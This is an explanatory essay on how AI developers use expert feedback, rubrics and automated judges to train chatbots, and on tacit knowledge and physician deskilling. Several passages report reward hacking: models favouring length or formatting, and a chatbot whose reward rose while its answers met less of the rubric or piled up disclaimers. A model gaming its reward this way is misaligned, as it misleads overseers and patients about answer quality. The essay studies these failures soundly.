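# Expert judgment in AI oversight: what experts cannot put into words, and whether AI use erodes their skill

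## What do AI developers ask of experts, and what might go wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from vast amounts of text and then from people's judgments of what they write. Developers can hire almost anyone to judge answers to everyday questions, but for medicine, law, science and programming they need people who know the field. These experts compare and correct answers, write example answers and draw up scoring criteria, all of which is called *expert feedback*. Developers use it both to train models and to evaluate them.

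According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and their comments become scoring criteria. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, so what the physicians convey, or fail to convey, can affect the answers many people receive.

The practice depends on two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that experts' feedback contains the judgment that makes them worth asking. The second is that experts keep this judgment once they work with AI every day.

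### From one choice to a training signal

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since the morning and feels worse on the stairs, and asks whether it could be heartburn. A physician working for the developer compares two answers. Answer A lists heartburn, a strained muscle and anxiety as likely causes and suggests an antacid. Answer B tells the man to call an ambulance now and explains why. The physician picks B. The developer stores only the question, the two answers and which one the physician preferred.

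A *reward model* turns many such marks into a scoring device. It is usually a language model whose output is a single number, r, for a given question and answer. In the standard method, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points for B gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices that physicians made. It can then score answers that no physician has read. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement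 Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls it the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

The data doesn't include the physician's reason for choosing B. The reward model has to infer from thousands of pairs what made the preferred answers better, and it can infer the wrong thing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on an answer's length, its formatting or the raters' biases.

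Developers therefore also ask experts for reasons, in the form of a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually with points. For the man with the tight chest, the physician might give 5 points for telling him to call emergency services at once, 3 for naming the warning signs, and 2 for not calling a harmless cause likely. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but leaves out the warning signs earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

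A rubric can include clinical caution. Gunjal and colleagues print one for a patient whose blood has turned dangerously acidic. The usual formula yields a dose of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the rubric gives five points for recommending only about 150 in the first four hours, and four more for explaining the danger of correcting too fast. Because that caution can be put into words, a machine can check for it. A language model drafted this rubric from a reference answer. The chatbot that Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics drafted this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. It scored 32.0% when the model drafted the rubrics without reference answers, and 34.8% when people wrote them. A language model seems able to draft rubrics, but it drafts better ones when it has a good answer to work from.

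Applying rubrics takes more labour than physicians can supply. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 2,500 cases for *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Each case took roughly eight to sixteen hours of physician time. Checking one answer per case from each of eleven models against every criterion requires 825,000 separate verdicts. These verdicts come from an *automated judge*, a language model that receives the case, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short rationale. Training works similarly. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, no physician took part at this stage. The chatbot wrote sixteen answers to each question, a judge scored them, and the algorithm made the better-scoring ones more likely.

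### Where judgment can drop out

Doctors sometimes know that something is wrong before they know what. In *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, a focus-group study, Dutch general practitioners described a "sense of alarm", a feeling that something is wrong, without objective arguments for it, and that they need to act. The experience is regular enough that 27 Dutch and Belgian practitioners agreed on a description of it in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues, 2009). *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* reports interviews with family physicians who had suspected a blood clot in a patient's lung. They used no decision rule, and the sense of alarm was among their main reasons for referring the patient.

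*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Some kinds are easier to draw out than others. It is unclear whether the sense of alarm counts as tacit knowledge, because these studies record that doctors have the feeling and act on it but do not measure how often it is right. *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* ends by calling for research on the feeling's accuracy before anyone teaches it.

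Such a doctor may sense that a chatbot's answer is off even though it is accurate and courteous. When comparing two answers, the doctor can still vote for the other one. If the cause of the unease is in the text and enough other doctors react to it, a reward model may learn to give lower scores to answers that contain it. With a rubric, the unease has no effect until the doctor can put it into words.

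Even when the doctor can state a reason, there may be no place to record it. A comparison form only lets the doctor choose between two answers. The *ClinConsensus* rubrics have room for reasons, but they weight every criterion equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights cannot reflect how much worse some clinical errors are than others. If a rubric lists both "rules out a heart attack" and "gives advice on diet", an answer that misses either one loses one thirtieth of the score.

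Zheng and colleagues also had hospital physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers against the rubrics. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so what physicians write differs considerably from what physicians list as the content of a good answer. This may simply be because doctors write tersely and leave out what they take for granted. But in that case, the rubric mostly measures how much an answer spells out, and a chatbot can become very good at spelling things out.

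Expert judgment can also be lost when an automated judge applies a rubric. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to come for checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this differs by region. One criterion requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot said only that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, had another model delete the content the criterion required, and scored them again. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When a chatbot was trained on such verdicts, its reward rose, but its answers came to meet less of the rubric, according to a panel of three stronger models.

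Both judges are small, cheap models, and the auditors were stronger models, not physicians, so the percentages do not carry over to automated judges in general. Cheap judges are still attractive in training, though, because it needs so many verdicts; Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini too. The wording also causes part of the trouble. An answer can meet "considers the patient's location" without meeting "asks for the patient's location," and an expert writing for colleagues would hardly notice the difference.

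Colleagues do not always agree on what a criterion means either. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians judging whether an answer met each criterion agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Some of what looks like misreading by a machine is therefore vagueness in the criterion. Training can make that vagueness harmful. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of rubric-based training in medicine, warns that a chatbot may pile up disclaimers and satisfy the criteria that a judge detects easily, but neglect less explicit points that matter clinically.

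### What daily work with AI may do to the physician

So far we have assumed that the physician does not change from one rating to the next. Some years later, the same physician might work in a clinic where an AI system proposes a diagnosis for every patient. The physician would still be an *overseer*, a person who rates, checks or corrects an AI system's work. The law may require an overseer, since the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that catching errors depends on how detectable they are and on whether the overseer can recognise them.

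Developers still need experts who can tell better answers from worse, even when a model's answers are better than the experts' own. OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Instant higher, with fewer missed warning signs. That finding depends on the panel's ability to judge the answers, and a developer that can no longer rely on that ability loses the means of checking the next model.

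Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, name three ways in which working with AI could damage clinical skills. One is *deskilling*, the loss of an existing skill through lack of use. A physician who has relied for years on a machine's printed interpretation of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, may no longer be able to read them unaided. Berzin and Topol cite automated electrocardiogram reading as a case where deskilling has already occurred. Studies of colonoscopy provide newer, much-debated evidence.

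*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people normally learn it. A trainee who always reads the system's list of possible causes of chest pain before making their own may never learn to tell an inflamed heart lining from a clot in the lung. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) proposes that senior doctors run the same risk, because even a doctor with decades of experience is a novice when faced with a presentation they have never seen. Greengrass says this proposal needs testing.

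*Mis-skilling* means learning wrong habits or beliefs from faulty AI output. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, produced it in the laboratory by having participants play doctors and sort tissue samples with the help of an AI system that made systematic errors. Participants kept making the same errors after the system was removed. In a follow-up, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave participants 60 samples to sort with the system and then 25 without it, using a simple rule based on whether dark or light cells predominated. A warning about AI errors helped, but people who had worked with the system still made more mistakes than people who had worked alone throughout. The experiments show that people can absorb an AI system's errors. Because the disease was invented and the task needed no medical training,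 they don't show how readily an experienced physician would do so.

*Automation bias*, by contrast, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking while the system is in use. A physician may overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or drop a correct view because the system gave a wrong one. If the system calls a patient's chest pain muscular, the physician agrees, and the patient turns out to have had a heart attack, one cannot tell from the error alone whether the physician lacks any skill. A physician who gets a similar case right with the system switched off had the skill and failed to use it, which is automation bias. Getting it wrong may mean that the physician lost the skill, never had it, or learned the system's mistake.

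This is why *unassisted performance*, how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, is such an important measure. A single test may not show whether a skill has faded or never formed, because both can produce the same wrong answer. Earlier test results would help to distinguish them. Greengrass also predicts that people relearn a faded skill faster than they learn a new one, so the speed of learning would be a second way to tell.

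If physicians lose their skill, the judgment they wrote into a rubric is still preserved there. But judgment that nobody has written down may survive only in people who practise it, so if AI takes over the practice, that judgment could disappear without any record of the loss. This is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong in two ways. Reward models might learn from enough comparisons what experts cannot state, in which case the judgment would outlive the experts. Or experts might keep their skill with very little practice. Greengrass offers a testable claim about this second possibility, that the amount and kind of reasoning clinicians still do themselves while using AI should predict how well they later perform without it. Testing the whole hypothesis would require cases on which experts agree with one another but no rubric predicts their verdict. The test would compare how well experts who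 still practise unaided and experts who have stopped judge those cases without AI.

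## What do experts know that they cannot say?

Whether a doctor's unease about an answer can go into a rubric depends on why the doctor has not put it into words. Perhaps nobody has asked. The doctor may be unaware of the cues that caused the feeling, or the cues may mean something only to people who have spent years among other doctors. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying physicists in the early 1970s.

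### What Polanyi meant

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from ordinary skills. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and some are quite wrong about how they do it. The rule for balancing, given in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964), is that a cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v.

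r ∝ v² / α

Doubling a bicycle's speed makes its curve four times as wide, and doubling its tilt makes the curve half as wide, but knowing this doesn't help anyone learn to ride.

Recognition works in a similar way. Any description of a friend's face also fits millions of strangers, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. In Polanyi's day, the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same class. Students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

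Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on many small clues while attending to the whole that they make up. A blind man exploring with a stick, for example, relies on the jerks against his palm but notices the kerb it touches. If we attend to the clues instead, we stop perceiving the whole, as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. A clue also looks different once we isolate it. If Polanyi is right, a doctor who breaks an impression down into rubric criteria may end up with a list of features that no longer add up to the impression.

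When Polanyi wrote that people "cannot tell" some of what they know, he allowed that someone could still find it out. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters knew which syllables they were. Polanyi's point was that a teacher can point to examples, but the pupil has to discover what they have in common. A reward model learning from a physician's comparisons is in much the same position, because it gets examples with no explanation of what links them.

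### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi thought all these cases had the same structure. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into types according to what keeps it tacit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but so far hasn't, perhaps because nobody has realised that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of the TEA laser, an early high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, as that group did. This kept the connecting lead short. A long lead has too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current) for the laser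 to work. Builders could get this right without understanding why, and once somebody did understand, they could explain it to others in a sentence.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can state the rule for balancing and engineers can build a machine that follows it, but a person has to practise. Some clinical skills are also somatic, such as tapping a patient's chest and judging the sound and feel. These skills are of little use to a chatbot that only writes text, but an overseer may need them to check whether the chatbot's advice fits the patient.

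*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires knowing when to give way and what a driver's glance means, which differ between cities and change over time. Collins holds that we do not know how to make such knowledge explicit. People acquire it by living among those who have it, and any written rules would require further judgment about when to apply them.

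Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between *mimeomorphic* actions, such as a soldier's salute, which can be done by repeating the same movement every time, and *polimorphic* actions, which have to change with the setting. A greeting is polimorphic because the same words and gestures can come across as friendly, sarcastic or mad. Medical advice contains both kinds. Giving the correct emergency number is the same act for every patient, and a rubric can easily check it. Breaking bad news gently has to vary, because a sentence that comforts one patient may sound glib to another.

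A doctor's sense of alarm could draw on all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Patiently questioning the doctor, or watching them work, might bring out the relational part. If Collins is right, the collective part will be hard to put into words, and the best a developer can do is collect judgments from people who have it.

### Can someone judge work that they cannot do?

It is not obvious who has this knowledge. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk and judge as the field's members do without being able to do the work. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with those members.

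The term came out of Collins's research. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. He could not do a calculation or help build a detector, but he could argue competently with the physicists. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, print part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American detector project. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level that the 4-kilometre detectors required, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling", a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the large detectors would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether the new set-up could bring new noise. Barish agreed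 that it could, but replied that this would be an engineering problem and not a fundamental one.

Collins then tested his ability in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one. Seven could not tell which was which, and two took Collins for the physicist. The rules favoured him somewhat, because they excluded mathematics and personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious marks of style. The test therefore covered what people can say about the field in ordinary prose, which is also most of what a chatbot produces.

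By 2015 Collins had been seeing much less of the physicists for some years, and he repeated the exercise to find out what he had lost. One of the eight new questions asked which kinds of telescope astronomers should use to follow up an alert that reached them a day late. This time several groups answered the questions, and several groups marked the anonymized answers, scoring each from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

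| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Astronomers in the same department | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

For oversight, how people marked the answers is more interesting than how they answered. Collins put the specialists ten points above the astronomers, much as the specialists did. The social scientists new to the subject could hardly tell the groups apart, and a physics degree did not guarantee that a marker could. Of the two physicists from other fields who marked the answers, one picked out the specialists, but the other gave every group between 17 and 19. A developer who needs a cardiologist's judgment may therefore not get it from a doctor in another specialty.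 The samples were very small, though, and Collins designed the test, took it and marked it.

Collins also made a mistake on the test. One question asked why a future detector should be built underground, and he thought the physicists had answered it wrongly. He believed the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered far more. An overseer with similarly outdated knowledge would confidently mark down a correct answer.

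A short conversation can put facts like this one right. Collins was more troubled by no longer knowing whose opinion to take seriously. When LIGO's first detection set off a flood of emails in September 2015, he looked at messages from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. He reckons he would have known 40 a few years earlier. Without that knowledge, he could not tell how much weight to give to what half of them wrote.

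An overseer may therefore judge work well without being able to do it, but only after long immersion among people who do it, and only while that contact lasts. Collins and Evans add that a field's talk depends on people who practise it and would wither or become distorted without them, though they say this idea still needs testing. If it is right, experts who stop practising could go on judging AI output for some time by staying in contact with those who still practise, but not if AI took over the practice from everyone.

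### How well do the two kinds of expertise separate?

One person's success at one test cannot establish a general distinction, so Collins and Evans turned the *imitation game* into a method. The game began as a parlour game in which men and women pretend to be each other, and Alan Turing adapted it into his test for machines. In Collins and Evans's version, a member of a group questions another member and an outsider who pretends to belong, and judges try to tell the two apart. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. The theory predicts this, because blind people spend their lives in conversation with sighted people, while few sighted people spend theirs among the blind. According to Times Higher Education's *The imitation game*, the two sociologists also wanted to know whether atheists can pass as Christians and straight people as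 gay.

Some critics find the standard too high. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, would grant this expertise to anyone who can interact "interestingly" and productively with a field's experts, so that more people could contribute to technical decisions. Collins and Evans answer that nobody has to pass an imitation game to qualify, but that a looser definition would include people who only feel that they understand. They give the example of parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their child's autism, and who had read a great deal and cared intensely but could not tell which papers researchers took seriously. The stricter definition seems safer for oversight, since an overseer who can chat with cardiologists but cannot spot their mistakes is of little help.

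Goddiksen (2014) treated classroom teaching as a possible source of interactional expertise, and argued that Collins and Evans had defined interactional and contributory expertise vaguely and inconsistently. Reyes Galindo and Duarte (2015) replied in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* that this view of teaching leaves out the tacit knowledge people pick up only among working researchers. A course makes students fluent in physics as it is taught, not in physics at the research front. But Goddiksen had a point about the definitions. *Expertise revisited II*, the sequel to Collins and Evans's paper, acknowledges that it is hard to say where practice ends and talk begins, because interactional expertise is defined partly in terms of contributory expertise.

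The hardest question is whether people can ever learn what experts understand through talk alone. Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who had learned only by talking could do as well as a practitioner in a purely verbal test. Ribeiro, another sociologist, found that people with deeper practical immersion understood things better. Collins and Evans reply that these people also hear more of the talk, so the finding cannot show whether practice or talk made the difference. That objection is fair, but it also applies to their own evidence, because Collins visited laboratories for decades and nobody can say how much he learned by looking.

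The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer could not be intelligent without a body like ours. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat countered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back. Collins thinks they concede most of what matters with this reply, because it implies that a person needs very little body to learn from conversation. In his view, a community needs bodies that can play tennis to develop a language of tennis, but an individual can learn that language without playing. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is weak evidence because he wrote it for another purpose. They now think some conditions present from birth may require changes to the conjecture.

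Developers can leave that question open because most of the experts they hire have practised. Developers need to know how long these experts' judgment stays good once they do less of the work.

### Why ten physicists ignored a paper

Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that part of being an expert is knowing which published work to take seriously and which to ignore. He had studied this after a university physicist sent him a paper, late in 2010, arguing that LIGO could never work because its light travels through a vacuum. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins reports that he sent the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, although one conceded that the author "knows how to write a scientific paper". Only one thought he could dismiss it on purely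 technical grounds.

Collins used the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. Five do not depend on its text. A physicist's training directs attention to other literature, the physicists had not heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, and the author had little record of achievement. The other three come from the text: the style, a reference list that repeated the same few authors and journals, and a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long ago stopped answering. Even these mean little to a reader who does not know what is normal. One respondent pointed out that Collins's own draft cited its author about as often as Clapham's did. Despite decades around the field, Collins could use only the point about relativity.

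Collins and Thorne base their case against language models on this list. They argue that physicists learn such judgments mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, while language models learn from writing and take no part in those conversations. The models can therefore repeat what a field has settled, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, but they will go wrong where experts have not yet written their judgments down.

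But much of the information outside a paper is still written down somewhere. A model with web access can look up an author's publications, as some of the physicists did. The paper's own text also reveals more than one might expect. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) examined the software that the preprint server arXiv uses to flag doubtful submissions by their vocabulary and style. The software would have flagged Clapham's paper. Over one year, it also flagged 88% of the physics papers that human moderators later rejected, excluding those it could not process. So word patterns were enough to flag most of the papers that insiders rejected, without any conversation with physicists.

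The filter failed on a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of the field, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost their credibility some twenty years earlier. The paper looked respectable, even exciting, and the filter let it through. When Collins asked physicists about it in the 1990s, he found that nobody else had read it. This is the best evidence that some judgment leaves no trace in a text. Collins has since made that judgment public in his books, so a language model trained on them could have the information the filter lacked.

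### Is missing conversation the reason that models fail?

Collins and Thorne changed the famous Monty Hall problem to test models on something new. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models they tried in April 2025 answered yes. None of these answers took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. All ten people whose answers they counted considered this.

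They had left out four replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the solution to the original puzzle, so ten out of fourteen is a fairer figure. They had also explained the original puzzle to these people first, which may have encouraged them to look for a twist. The difference is still large, but a lack of expert conversation does not explain it well, because much has been written about what people would need after a catastrophe. The models probably had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. Collins and Thorne suggest another explanation, "overshadowing", in which a much-discussed answer crowds out the details of the question.

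The same doubt applies to a test in Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They asked models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that LIGO could not detect so heavy a pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low for its search. Spotting the frequency problem may well require an insider's feel for the instrument, but the neutron star limit is textbook physics, so most of the models missed something that is already written down.

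In the main experiment, Collins and colleagues loaded ten fringe papers into a customised version of ChatGPT and instructed it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. They did this once for gravitational waves and once for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether the constant follows from the best way of packing objects together, ordinary ChatGPT answered that this had no theoretical basis and received a 7 and an 8. The customised version answered yes and received two zeros. Choosing the papers took only about ten hours per topic, so it is easy to make a chatbot promote fringe science in fluent prose. But the instructions ruled out the comparison that would have exposed the papers, so the experiment does not show whether the model could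 have recognised them as fringe.

Collins and Thorne's explanation of how models improve is also hard to test. In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a Monty Hall problem with glass doors, and it advised switching as usual, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed the puzzle online, or that developers had put the answer in by hand, and they expect the same to happen with the apocalypse version. They may be right, but this lets them attribute a model's failure to missing discussion and its success to discussion that has since appeared. Testing their view against the view that models have become better at reasoning requires a problem that nobody has written about. They tried two, with opposite results. All 20 models failed the apocalypse puzzle. But when Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats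 defecate on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

Their own evidence therefore contradicts the strong version of their claim, that models fail whenever a question is new, but is consistent with a weaker version. Experts reach some judgments in conversation long before anyone publishes them, and until then a model that learns only from publications has to infer them from indirect signs.

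### What follows for expert feedback

Expert feedback shortens that delay. When a physicist prefers the answer that leaves out Clapham's argument, that preference records a judgment that might otherwise have come up only in conversation. Collins and Thorne allow for this, writing that people could add elements of spoken discussion to a model by hand. But they doubt that it would be enough, because a physicist's judgment also rests on a long apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which structures what the physicist later hears.

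If Collins and Thorne are right, feedback should help a model judge papers like those the experts rated, but help little with surprising papers that appear later. If models can instead learn from examples as Polanyi's pupils do, the benefit should carry over to new cases. To test this, insiders could judge papers that appeared after the feedback and that nobody has yet discussed in writing. Two versions of a model, one trained on the feedback and one not, would judge the same papers. If the trained version agreed with the insiders much more than the other did, conversation would matter less than Collins and Thorne believe.

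On either view, developers have to keep getting feedback from experts who are still in touch with their field. Feedback from someone who last followed gravitational-wave physics in 2000 would have taught a model the outdated explanation that detectors are built underground because of the wind.

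## When does expert judgment deserve trust?

An expert who cannot explain a verdict may have noticed something real, or may be relying on personal taste or making a mistake, and often can't tell which. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching candidates in field tests and an interview, he felt sure how well they would do, even once figures from the training school had shown that the assessments predicted almost nothing. In the 1980s another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no flaw, which worked well.

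Kahneman and Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, expecting to disagree. They conclude that confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, because right and wrong intuitions feel the same. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is weak or redundant.

Other people can check an expert's judgment even when the expert cannot explain it. If a physician rates the same answer differently a month later, at least part of the rating was noise. If the physician consistently prefers answers that open with reassurance and equally good colleagues do not, the preference may be a matter of taste. But a lone dissenter may have seen what everyone else missed, and a whole profession can share a mistake, so the best check is to compare the judgment with what happened afterwards. For example, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out babies with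 life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did this, but the later test results showed that they had a skill.

### Regular surroundings and practice with feedback

Often nobody knows how an expert's earlier judgments turned out. In those cases, Kahneman and Klein look at how the expert could have learned. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many good bets, but good bets pay more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognise them. Public information gives stock pickers no such cues, because if it showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

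Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and the resulting cases made his hunches look correct.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. His review sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed in them.

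| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

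Most of the people in the second row have to predict what other people will do. Grain and soil don't change while an expert judges them, and someone can measure them afterwards.

Kahneman and Klein think most professions belong in the last row of the table. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. By the same logic, a physician who recognises a heart attack from a description may have no special skill at judging which of two answers will persuade a frightened man to call an ambulance. Professionals and the people who hire them rarely notice where their skill ends.

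### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, forecast outcomes such as success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

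Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 of them, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. The formula also costs far less to use than a clinician.

The formulas did better than the clinicians mainly because statistics can detect weak cues and a formula treats identical cases identically. The tasks offered only weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies showed clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used, so Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that clinicians are inept.

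But fitting such a formula requires a record of past outcomes, and developers seldom have one for the questions they put to experts. For example, nobody records what happens to the people who read each chatbot answer. For such cases, Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed building the formula from the expert's own judgments instead.

### A formula that copies the expert

To copy a doctor in this way, a researcher collects several hundred cases and records the same cues for each, such as age, blood pressure and how long the pain has lasted. The doctor rates every case. The researcher then finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the cues match the doctor's ratings as closely as possible, whether or not those ratings were correct.

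An equation from the *lens model*, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when the copy will be more accurate than the doctor:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every symbol is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
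- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the expert's judgments.
- G is how closely the predictions of these two formulas match, and so whether the expert gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is high if the expert tends to be right when departing from the formula.

The copy never departs from its formula, so its accuracy is G·Re. Suppose that G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.6. The copy then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For the expert, the first term is 0.63 × 0.6, or about 0.38, and the second is C × 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.57 × C. If C is 0.1, the expert scores about 0.44, well below the copy, because most of the expert's departures from the formula are noise, which the copy leaves out. If C is 0.5, the expert scores about 0.66, so replacing the expert with the copy lowers accuracy. The two break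 even when C is about 0.44.

### How much do experts add to their own formula?

In Goldberg's study, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients. They saw only each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each clinician's copy was a linear model fitted to that clinician's ratings. Accuracy, the correlation between ratings and actual diagnoses, averaged 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their copies. Of the 29 clinicians, 25 did worse than their own copies. C, the correlation between what linear models miss in the clinicians' ratings and what they miss in the diagnoses, averaged only 0.08.

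Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better still, with an accuracy of 0.35. A copy of this pooled judgment did slightly worse, at 0.33. Pooling cancels much of the noise and keeps valid judgment that a formula would miss, but it takes a lot of expert time because every expert has to rate every case.

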